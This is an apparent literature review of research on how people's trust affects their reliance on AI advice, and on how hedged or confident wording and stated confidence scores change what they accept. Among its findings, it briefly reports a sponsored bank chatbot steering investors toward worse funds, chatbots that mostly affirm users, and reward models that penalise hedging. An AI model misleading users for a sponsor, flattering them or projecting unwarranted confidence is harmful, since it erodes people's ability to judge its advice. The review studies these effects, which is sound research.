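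A correlation can be positive overall and negative within every group only if the groups differ a lot, which here would mean that one group trusted AI much more than the others and also used its predictions much more. But the groups had similar average trust scores (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and used similar shares of the predictions (52%, 58% and 54%). Three negative correlations of that size should therefore produce a negative correlation overall, so the reported figures can't all be right.

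A labelling mistake may be the cause. Weighted by group size, the three negative correlations average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence. The group figures would make sense if they described how often people used the evidence but were mislabelled "AI agreement". The positive correlation agrees with the regression coefficient and standard error reported with it, so 0.425 is probably the correct figure, but confirming that would require the original data.

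*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a July 2026 PhD thesis by one of the researchers, includes a later version of the paper. The thesis, which is also the source of the 0.425 discussed in the previous section, repeats all the conflicting figures without explaining them. It calls the trust scale "subjective reliance", which fits several of the statements better. For instance, participants rated whether they would feel comfortable acting on the system's information and whether they could always rely on it. All ten statements were about this one system, so at best the positive correlation links reliance to learned trust.

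Trusting people may follow more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones, partly because they check fewer of them. In the study, more trusting participants reported using the evidence less, and one of the less trusting wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In the thesis version, participants used the AI's prediction 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. But some may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the prediction, so checking may not be why they rejected it.

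### Trust and dependence in automation research

In research on older kinds of automation, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) found that people's general propensity to trust influenced how much they trusted a particular automated system after using it (cited in Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). This supports part of the dispositional view, but the finding is about trust in the system rather than use of it.

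General trust in AI can influence how much people trust a particular system, and that trust can influence whether they use it, yet general trust may still predict use poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general trust correlates 0.4 with trust in a system, and trust in the system correlates 0.4 with using it. If general trust affects use only through trust in the system, it will correlate only 0.16 with use (0.4 × 0.4).

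Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, meaning what they do with it. They describe the average correlation between the two across people as "quite low" and conclude that more trusting people don't necessarily depend on automation more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

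Other pooled research has mostly looked at what causes trust rather than what people do once they have it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), for example, combined 30 studies of what makes people trust automation.

The puzzle results may be closer to the low correlations found for automation than odds ratios of 3 or 4 suggest, although trust still seems to have mattered more in the puzzles. The odds ratio of 2.51 from the time-limit experiment corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.45 between trust and how inclined a person is to follow a single answer. The true correlation is lower, because this upper limit ignores all other differences between people and between puzzles.

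People who trust an automated system may still prefer to do a task themselves if they are confident in their own ability. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes experiments on tasks such as managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

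Depending on something may also lead people to trust it. Patton traces this idea to a 1989 paper by Sheridan, who suggested that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to trust them.

### Attitudes measured before the task

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by asking 810 volunteers for their opinion of AI before the task. The volunteers then judged whether each of ten statements about food, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", was a fact or a myth. For each statement, they could click to see ChatGPT's answer and click again for its explanation. Six of the ten AI answers were right, and the instructions warned that the AI might make mistakes.

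The researchers were mainly interested in how people make decisions, especially "buckpassing", a tendency to leave decisions to others. People who score high on it agree with statements like "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". High scorers looked at the AI's answer for 33% of the food statements and low scorers for 25%. The evidence for this difference was weaker after the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06).

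People who scored higher on buckpassing also reported relying on the AI more. Each point on the 12-point scale raised the odds of greater reported reliance by 9%. They also spent less time on the explanations they opened. The average was 14 seconds, and each point reduced it by about 0.4 seconds. People who scored high on vigilance, a tendency to gather information carefully before deciding, spent longer on them.

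People who tend to leave decisions to others, a habit called buckpassing, may also leave them to a chatbot, even if they don't think especially well of chatbots. Some of the stable differences in how people use AI could therefore come from a general willingness to defer, which a questionnaire on trust in AI would measure only indirectly.

People who believed beforehand that conversational AI usually or always gives correct information had about 29% higher odds of looking at its answer than people who didn't. If 30% of the less positive group looked, that would mean about 36% of the more positive group did. The more positive group also had 41% higher odds of reporting greater reliance afterwards. The measure of opinion was crude because it reduced one question to two groups, and the less positive group included 64 people who said they didn't know what conversational AI was. A better questionnaire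 might show a stronger link.

All the traits that Mei and colleagues measured, including age, education and knowledge of nutrition, together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether people looked at the AI's answer. Adding the remaining differences between people and between food statements raised this to 47%. Much of that probably reflects stable personal habits, since some participants never looked at the AI's answers and others always did. Decision-making style and opinion of AI explain little of it.

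Most people who looked at the AI's answer followed it. They judged 90% of the statements correctly when the answer was right and 23% when it was wrong. There were only two options, so they followed about 77% of the wrong answers they saw. Both rates are close to those in the laboratory puzzle experiment. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who didn't look at it judged 57% of the statements correctly, though these may have been people who already knew the answer.

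Mei and colleagues linked opinion of AI and buckpassing to consulting the AI and to reported reliance, but they did not test whether either predicted these rates of following its answers. Other researchers could use their published data to check whether people who thought well of AI at the start were more likely to accept its mistakes.

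## Do people who dislike or distrust AI discount its advice?

Many people who would rather ask a human still change their decisions when an AI system advises them, often as much as they would after human advice. This is the best evidence against the view that general trust in AI determines who relies on it. It is not conclusive, because most of it compares average responses to AI and human advice, and those can be equal even if distrustful people give AI advice less weight.

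### Paid investment decisions

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three investment experiments in which more than 1,250 people could win or lose real money, and published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026. According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper, participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from either a human or an AI, chosen at random, and could change the amount. In all three experiments, they gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's.

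In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations. On this evidence, Ben's low opinion of chatbots would help predict whether he asks a person or a chatbot for advice, but not how receptive he would be to what the chatbot recommends.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) and a poster of the same name by Musso and Kappes describe two investment experiments, one with 138 people and 32 rounds and the other with 578 people and 26 rounds. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that people moved a little under halfway from their first investment to the recommended one. The average preference was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). That preference is mild, so we shouldn't expect it to make much difference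 to how people use advice.

People who strongly preferred human advisers followed human advice more, and people who strongly preferred AI followed AI advice more. The dispositional view predicts this pattern, at least for people with strong opinions, despite the poster's conclusion that preferences "barely matter". The analysis also adjusted for acceptance of AI technology, which is close to general trust in AI. If accepting AI makes people both prefer an AI adviser and follow it, the adjustment would remove part of the relationship between preference and use of advice.

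People's intentions to take advice from each source predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. We would expect this from Ajzen and Fishbein's rule that attitudes predict behaviour best when both concern the same thing. A preference compares two advisers, whereas the weight of advice measures only how far a person follows the adviser they have, so someone can prefer a human and still think the AI is worth listening to.

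The experiments don't show whether people were right to listen to the AI because, as Antipov notes, Musso and Kappes did not test how accurate or profitable its recommendations were.

### Choosing an adviser and using its advice

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than a human. This bias is known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found a bias towards algorithms, known as algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than other people.

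The findings known as "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different behavior. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly asked people to choose whose forecasts would determine their pay, while Logg and colleagues mainly gave people advice and measured how far they revised an estimate. Someone could avoid choosing an algorithm as an adviser but still use its advice when given it.

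People choose an adviser partly for reasons unrelated to whether the advice will be right. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers, but could be reluctant to reveal an embarrassing problem to a human. They were willing to tell a financial adviser about a medical emergency but less willing to mention frivolous spending. Someone might therefore consult a chatbot despite considering it less competent. For a similar reason, Jaquiery and Yeung's *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* studied choice separately from influence. Earlier research had shown which advisers influence people, and the paper's nine experiments examined which advisers people pick.

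Once people can see a recommendation, they no longer have to guess what the adviser will be like. They can read the argument and compare it with what they already think, and even a sceptic may find it convincing.

### Judging the adviser and judging the argument

In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) tested whether people assess an adviser separately from its argument. They gave 196 people two difficult legal cases, one about granting parole and one about accepting an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for each decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and rated their support again. Some read that the argument came from a "legal advisor" and others that it came from an "AI legal advisor", but the arguments were the same.

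In the parole case, arguments in favour raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, the corresponding shifts were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The AI label made no clear difference to these shifts, although people approved of the AI adviser less. Its average approval was 49 out of 100 in the insanity case, compared with 59 for the human adviser. In the parole case, average approval was 54 for the AI and 62 for the human, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

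In a second study, 211 people each read about one case and saw a human and an AI argue opposite sides. Again, both persuaded people about equally. On a trust scale from 0 to 5, people rated the AI slightly lower than the human for performance (3.14 against 3.47), which covers competence and reliability. They rated it much lower for moral trust (2.54 against 3.48), which covers qualities such as integrity and benevolence.

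Aydin and Malle report that people's trust in the AI adviser was almost unrelated to how much they changed their minds, with correlations of −0.10 for performance trust and −0.05 for moral trust. In a sample of 211 people, correlations this low would rule out anything more than a weak positive link.

These correlations may be wrong, however, because the paper calculates the change in support as the second rating minus the first and doesn't mention reversing the sign for arguments against a decision. Suppose Ana and another trusting reader both start at 50. Ana reads an argument in favour and moves to 60, while the other reads an argument against and moves to 40. Both moved 10 points towards the advice, but without the reversal they score +10 and −10, which cancel out. Trust could then affect persuasion strongly and still show no correlation with it. This would also explain why persuasion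 was unrelated even to approval of the adviser "giving this particular advice", which we would expect to be higher among people the advice had convinced. The finding that AI and human advisers persuaded people equally on average doesn't depend on these correlations.

Participants also had nothing at stake, and they rated their trust only after reading the advice. All the arguments were well made, and Aydin and Malle suggest that weaker ones might persuade less if they came from an AI.

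The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports a similar gap in four studies with more than 2,600 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. But according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), people feel more positive about ethical advice from AI once they see how good it can be.

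### Higher ratings, similar donations

People can also trust an adviser more without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, while others had no discussion.

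Participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. Chance could easily explain the differences in donations.

The evidence that the AI had no effect is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues calculated that the data fit "no difference" between AI and human advice about five times as well as a difference. For AI advice compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4. The averages and test results imply a 95% interval from roughly £10 less to £1 more with AI advice, so the AI could have reduced donations by a meaningful amount.

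The content of the conversations may explain why the higher ratings made so little difference. About 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers, and both very rarely challenged the person outright. When advisers suggested an amount, the averages were nearly the same, £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. The AI's agreeableness seems to have come from the conversation, because when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

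Most participants therefore had little advice to accept or reject. Someone who plans to give £30 and hears that £30 is a fine choice will probably give £30 whether or not they trust the adviser. The experiment is good evidence that people's ratings of an adviser can be poor predictors of its influence, but it can't show whether distrustful people resist advice that contradicts them. Maier and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI before the conversations, so their data would allow a closer test, but their main analyses compare the three groups instead.

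### A chatbot with a financial interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice that could contradict people's own choices and had a right answer. Their participants decided how much to invest in each period and then chose between two fictional funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For a given investment, the final payout is:

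payout = (investment − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so which is better depends only on their fees. In an invented example, fund A charges an order fee of £1 on each purchase and a management fee of 4% at the end, while fund B charges £4 and 2%. For someone investing £100 each time, the fees leave £99 × 0.96 = £95.04 with fund A and £96 × 0.98 = £94.08 with fund B, so fund A is better. At £200, they leave £191.04 and £192.08, so fund B is better. Because each fund has one lower fee, finding the better fund takes some arithmetic.

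*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release on the study, reports 3,700 participants. Without advice, about 64% picked the better fund. The share was about 87% when a chatbot recommended the better fund and about 34% when it recommended the worse one. If nobody reacted to the advice by doing the opposite, the good advice corrected about two-thirds of the people who would have chosen badly, and the bad advice misled a little under half of those who would have chosen well.

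In another version, the researchers told participants that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank could benefit from their choice. Another participant played the bank and actually received a bonus if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Yet the bank's chatbot influenced choices about as much as the neutral one. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots increased the selection of sponsored products and disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

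Disclosure gives people a reason to distrust one particular adviser, which is different from a general distrust of AI. The lack of an effect could mean that people did not become more suspicious, or that they did but followed the advice anyway. Suspicion alone also wouldn't have helped them choose a fund. The bank gained from whichever fund its chatbot promoted, and a random draw determined whether that was the better or the worse one. To benefit from the warning, participants would have had to check the fees themselves.

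Financial knowledge gave limited protection against misleading AI advice. People who chose to invest larger amounts were generally more financially literate. More than 87% of them picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when the AI's advice was misleading.

The researchers also paid other participants to act as human advisers and promote one of the funds. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than these advisers. It raised the share of right choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. People were evidently not so averse to AI that they ignored its advice. But the chatbot and the humans wrote their own arguments, and an analysis of the transcripts tentatively suggests that the chatbot's were more persuasive. Participants could therefore have discounted the chatbot's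 advice because it came from an AI and still found it more convincing overall.

### Evidence that people prefer human advice

The main evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. It separates decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate what an adviser produces. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders had no significant preference. Decision-makers' preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

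This could explain why Aydin and Malle found equal persuasion, since their participants were bystanders to a legal case. It fits the investment experiments less well, because those participants' decisions affected their pay. Still, people may care less about the money in an online experiment than about their savings or health, so they may be more open to AI advice in an experiment than at a bank or a clinic.

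A preference for human advice can also mean choosing a human adviser, saying that one would follow a human, or actually moving further towards a human's recommendation. The American Marketing Association's summary doesn't separate these, and only the last would contradict Musso and Kappes. For example, the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes research in which people were less likely to follow financial advice if they knew that AI was involved, but the scenarios were imaginary.

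Roberts's dissertation at the London School of Economics provides more direct counter-evidence. In an investment task, 384 participants gave more weight to advice labeled as human than to advice labeled as AI, though only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. Roberts had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that people may discount AI advice for some recommendations and not for others.

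Results from other experiments are mixed. Greubel and colleagues report that Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found, in three paid experiments with 1,176 people, that participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. They also cite *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, as evidence that adding a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow AI advice. Maier and colleagues mention an experiment in which advice to be dishonest was equally effective from humans and AI, and another in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice.

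Part of the disagreement may come from how studies describe the AI to participants. Aydin and Malle discuss a 2021 proposal by Hou and Jung that people accept advice from an algorithm described as highly competent and reject advice from one described as less competent than a human. If so, the description of the system also affects reliance, and a person's response to one AI may not carry over to another.

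### How much can these results show?

Trust in AI may affect how much people use its advice even if, on average, they respond equally to AI and human advice. Suppose half the participants distrust AI and move their estimates 33% of the way to its advice, while the other half trust it and move 53%. If everyone moves 43% of the way to human advice, the averages are equal, even though distrustful people discount the AI and trusting people favour it. Conversely, the averages could differ even if trust has no effect, because everyone might discount AI by the same amount whatever they think of it.

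To test the dispositional view, researchers have to compare how trusting and distrustful people respond to AI advice. They also need human advice for comparison, because some people are open to advice from anyone. They are therefore testing for an interaction between trust and the type of adviser, which takes far more data to detect than a difference between averages.

For example, suppose a study gives 300 people an AI adviser and 300 a human one. Suppose also that the true correlation between trust in AI and the weight people give the advice is 0.2 for AI advice and zero for human advice. A standard test would detect the difference between these correlations about 70% of the time. If the first correlation were 0.1, it would do so only about 23% of the time.

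A correlation of 0.2 could still matter in practice. If the average weight people give to advice has a standard deviation of 0.25, each standard deviation of trust corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in weight. A fairly trusting person and a fairly distrustful one, two standard deviations apart, would have weights of about 0.48 and 0.38. Musso and Kappes's result counts against a large effect of trust on the use of AI advice, but a confidence interval for the interaction would be more informative than the lack of a significant result.

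In most of these experiments, participants also receive AI advice without asking for it. Outside the laboratory, people usually decide first whether to ask. Suppose Ana consults a chatbot on 80 of 100 questions and Ben on 20, and each adopts three-quarters of the answers they read. Ana adopts 60 answers and Ben 15. An experiment that gave both of them every answer would find no difference, even though Ana relies on AI four times as much in everyday life. If Ben asks less often because he distrusts AI, general trust greatly affects how much he relies on it without changing how he treats an answer he has read.

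Giving everyone the advice makes it easier to study how people use it. When people can choose whether to consult an AI, those who distrust it most may never see its answers, and the sceptics who do may be unusually open to it. Shaw and Nave let people choose and still found that trust predicted following, but they measured trust after the task. An experiment that measured trust beforehand, then gave some people AI advice automatically and let others request it, could show whether trust affects both whether people consult the AI and whether they follow its advice.

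People sometimes get AI advice without asking for it, and it may affect them much as requested advice does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions that they could decline to answer. Participants with access to AI advice, which was wrong, almost stopped declining, whether they had requested the advice or the researchers had displayed it unasked. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but their confidence nearly doubled. If unrequested advice also affects people who distrust AI, not asking for it will protect them less as more websites and apps display it automatically.

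## How does confident or hedged wording change what people accept?

People accept fewer answers when the wording expresses doubt. The drop is very large in experiments where they can judge only by the wording, and much smaller when they can read the whole answer and look things up. Doubtful wording helps people most when it appears on wrong answers, but many current models give most of their wrong answers without a hedge.

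A chatbot can signal how confident it is in four main ways. For the pen puzzle, it could give a numerical score ("10 cents, 60% confident"), an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems like 10 cents"), a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but I'd guess 10 cents") or a plain assertion ("The pen costs 10 cents").

### Plain answers pass for confident ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people 106 hard trivia questions about capital cities. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that opened with certainty and about 10% of those that opened with a hedge. They also relied on nearly 90% of the replies that had neither, so they seem to have taken the absence of a hedge as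 a sign of confidence.

The gap of about 80 points probably overstates the effect of wording in ordinary use. Participants never saw the answers, so they couldn't compare them with what they already knew, and choosing to look something up took no effort. The experiment is better evidence of what people take the words to mean.

How much people rely on confident or hedged wording varies with the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to bilingual people, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants relied on 66% of strongly confident openings in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so a Japanese "I think" may convey less doubt than an English one.

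How much people rely on a phrase also depends on what else the system writes. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Rel-A.I.* (2024), 50 people used two agents that shared a set of moderately confident phrases. One agent mixed these with expressions of certainty and the other with hedges. People relied on the shared phrases about 5 points more when they came from the less confident agent. The difference was larger for some phrases, including "I'm pretty sure it's", which presumably sounds weaker next to "I'm certain" than next to "it could be".

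Refusals don't seem to produce the same contrast. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants didn't see definite answers as more confident when they came from an AI system that sometimes refused, even though users might reasonably conclude that such a system is sure of the answers it does give.

### Hedges on answers that people can read and check

In the best-known experiment on hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions. A control group of 104 read plain answers from an AI search engine, half of them wrong. Two more groups, of 92 and 94, read the same answers, but half the answers opened with a hedge, in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The remaining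 114 people had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 64% to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy was 68%, but chance could explain these differences from the control group.

The table shows how often people followed right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, this rate is 100% minus people's accuracy, because anyone who rejected a wrong yes/no answer gave the right one.

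| Group and wording | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, plain answers | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

People without AI gave the same wrong answers as the AI only 35% of the time, so even the hedged answers misled some people.

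First-person hedges may have made people a little less ready to follow any answer, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. With these hedges, people followed wrong answers 8 percentage points less often and right answers only 3 points less often, but the two drops are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.34 and 0.36. The percentage for right answers fell less only because it was already close to 100%. With impersonal hedges, the drop in log-odds was larger for right answers (1.3) than for wrong ones (0.6). These conversions are rough because they start from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

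Raising the threshold helps when half the answers are incorrect, as they were here, but it could do harm with a more accurate system. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct. At the rates in the table, adding a first-person hedge to all 100 would make people reject about three more correct answers and one more incorrect one. An impersonal hedge would make them reject about ten more correct answers and one or two more incorrect ones.

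A hedge can also prompt people to check an answer, which could help them tell right answers from wrong ones even if the hedge doesn't indicate which are which. People reported using their own web searches for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the plain answers in the same group. If those searches had exposed many errors, we would expect the log-odds of acceptance to drop more for wrong answers than for right ones, and there is no sign of that. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that popular search engines didn't answer directly, so checking might help more with questions that are easier to look up.

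First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. People who saw first-person hedges followed 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 67% in the control group. They were also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). Impersonal hedges had neither effect.

Participants' explanations suggest a reason. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, or that the question was inherently hard (52% against 41%). "I'm not sure" describes the system, while "it's not clear" describes the evidence, so it makes sense that the first-person wording would reduce trust in the system more. If so, a cue in one answer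 affected learned trust, and comparing hedged and plain answers from the same system would miss part of the cue's effect.

### Hedges that appear on wrong answers

People do much better when hedges are informative. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues made every confidently worded answer right and every hedged one wrong. The 25 participants got feedback after each question and made the right decision 97% of the time.

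Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared well-placed hedges with ones that a real system could produce. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person who couldn't see the board told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" could refer to several pieces. For each move, participants judged how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and said what they would do next, so the study measured intended reliance.

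Participants who read the AI's original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. Another group read messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, plus hedges that the researchers had added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. The descriptions probably account for part of the improvement, because a group that got them without hedges was also more doubtful about the moves. On average, participants rated a move's chance of being right at 78 out of 100 with the original messages, 67 with descriptions, and 56 with descriptions and hedges. All three averages were higher than the share of moves that were right, which was 36%.

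A real system can't place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed another group messages with the same hedges, placed wherever GPT-4.1 had reported high uncertainty about which piece the person meant. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying wrong moves, so many hedges appeared on correct ones. Participants noticed the hedges just as much, rating the AI's apparent confidence at 57 out of 100, compared with 59 when the researchers had placed them. They let the hedges guide them, but didn't make better decisions.

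In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges came with a 9-point rise in accuracy, although the rise depended on the AI being wrong half the time. Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that hedges lower reliance without improving accuracy, which is wrong for first-person hedges.

### Numerical confidence scores

A confidence score such as "60%" is less ambiguous than a word such as "probably." It also lets readers apply different standards to different decisions, perhaps accepting 60% for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. But the score helps only if about 60% of the answers that carry it are right and readers have a better way to handle the other 40%.

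Poelitz and colleagues describe an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), in which people who saw confidence scores were more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but did not make better decisions. They tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so when a low score led them to reject its recommendation, their own judgement was often no better. However, Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which displaying a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying text and answering questions.

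In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with prepared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score that the model had given its whole answer. A third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the words the model had been least sure of highlighted in red.

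| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% |

The single score did not reduce over-reliance. People who saw it followed slightly fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones, though chance could explain both differences. One of the paper's tables gives somewhat different percentages but shows the same pattern for the single score. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

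Some displays of uncertainty made people less careful. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% overall, perhaps because the unmarked words then looked more reliable. People who saw a score for each step clicked on the sources less often (for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without scores) and ran fewer web searches. They may have felt that the system had already done the checking.

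Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's uncertainty estimates without selecting accurate ones, because they wanted to test what current systems produce. A more accurate score might have worked, so these results don't show that numbers are a poor way to express doubt.

### Does models' stated confidence match their accuracy?

In ordinary answers, models' hedges are only weakly related to their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. They did not ask the models to state their confidence. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones.

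Hedges were a useful warning, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But a reader who rejected only hedged answers would still have accepted three-quarters of the wrong ones. A reader given one right answer and one wrong one at random could try to identify the wrong one by picking the more doubtfully worded answer, and guessing when both were equally doubtful. This would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone.

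Sadi and colleagues also asked each question without a crucial detail, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27% against 22%), a difference that chance could explain. The researchers told the models in every test to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

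Part of the cause may be the way developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained to predict which they will prefer. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, people also preferred hedged texts less often than plain ones. Training on preferences like these would teach a chatbot to leave out hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models hedged little and favoured sounding helpful and decisive.

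Asking a model to put its confidence into words helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, which were wrong in 47% of their confidently worded answers. Rathi and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly confident English answers. Most of that improvement probably comes from GPT-4o being more accurate overall, because its confidently worded answers were only slightly more accurate than its other answers. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

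The best models do better when asked for a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% would average 0.1875.

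Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, so newer models don't always state their confidence more accurately. A model that is always right and always certain gets a perfect score of 0, so a good score can reflect knowledge rather than an ability to recognise mistakes.

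Stated probabilities may be right on average but of little use for deciding which answers to accept. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for probabilities in the puzzle task, its average confidence was 55% and its accuracy 53%. But a model with the same accuracy could match it just as well by stating 53% for every move, which wouldn't help the reader identify the wrong ones. GPT-4.1's probabilities were somewhat more useful, because when a right move was compared with a wrong one, the right move had the higher probability about 65% of the time.

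Smaller models are often much worse at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

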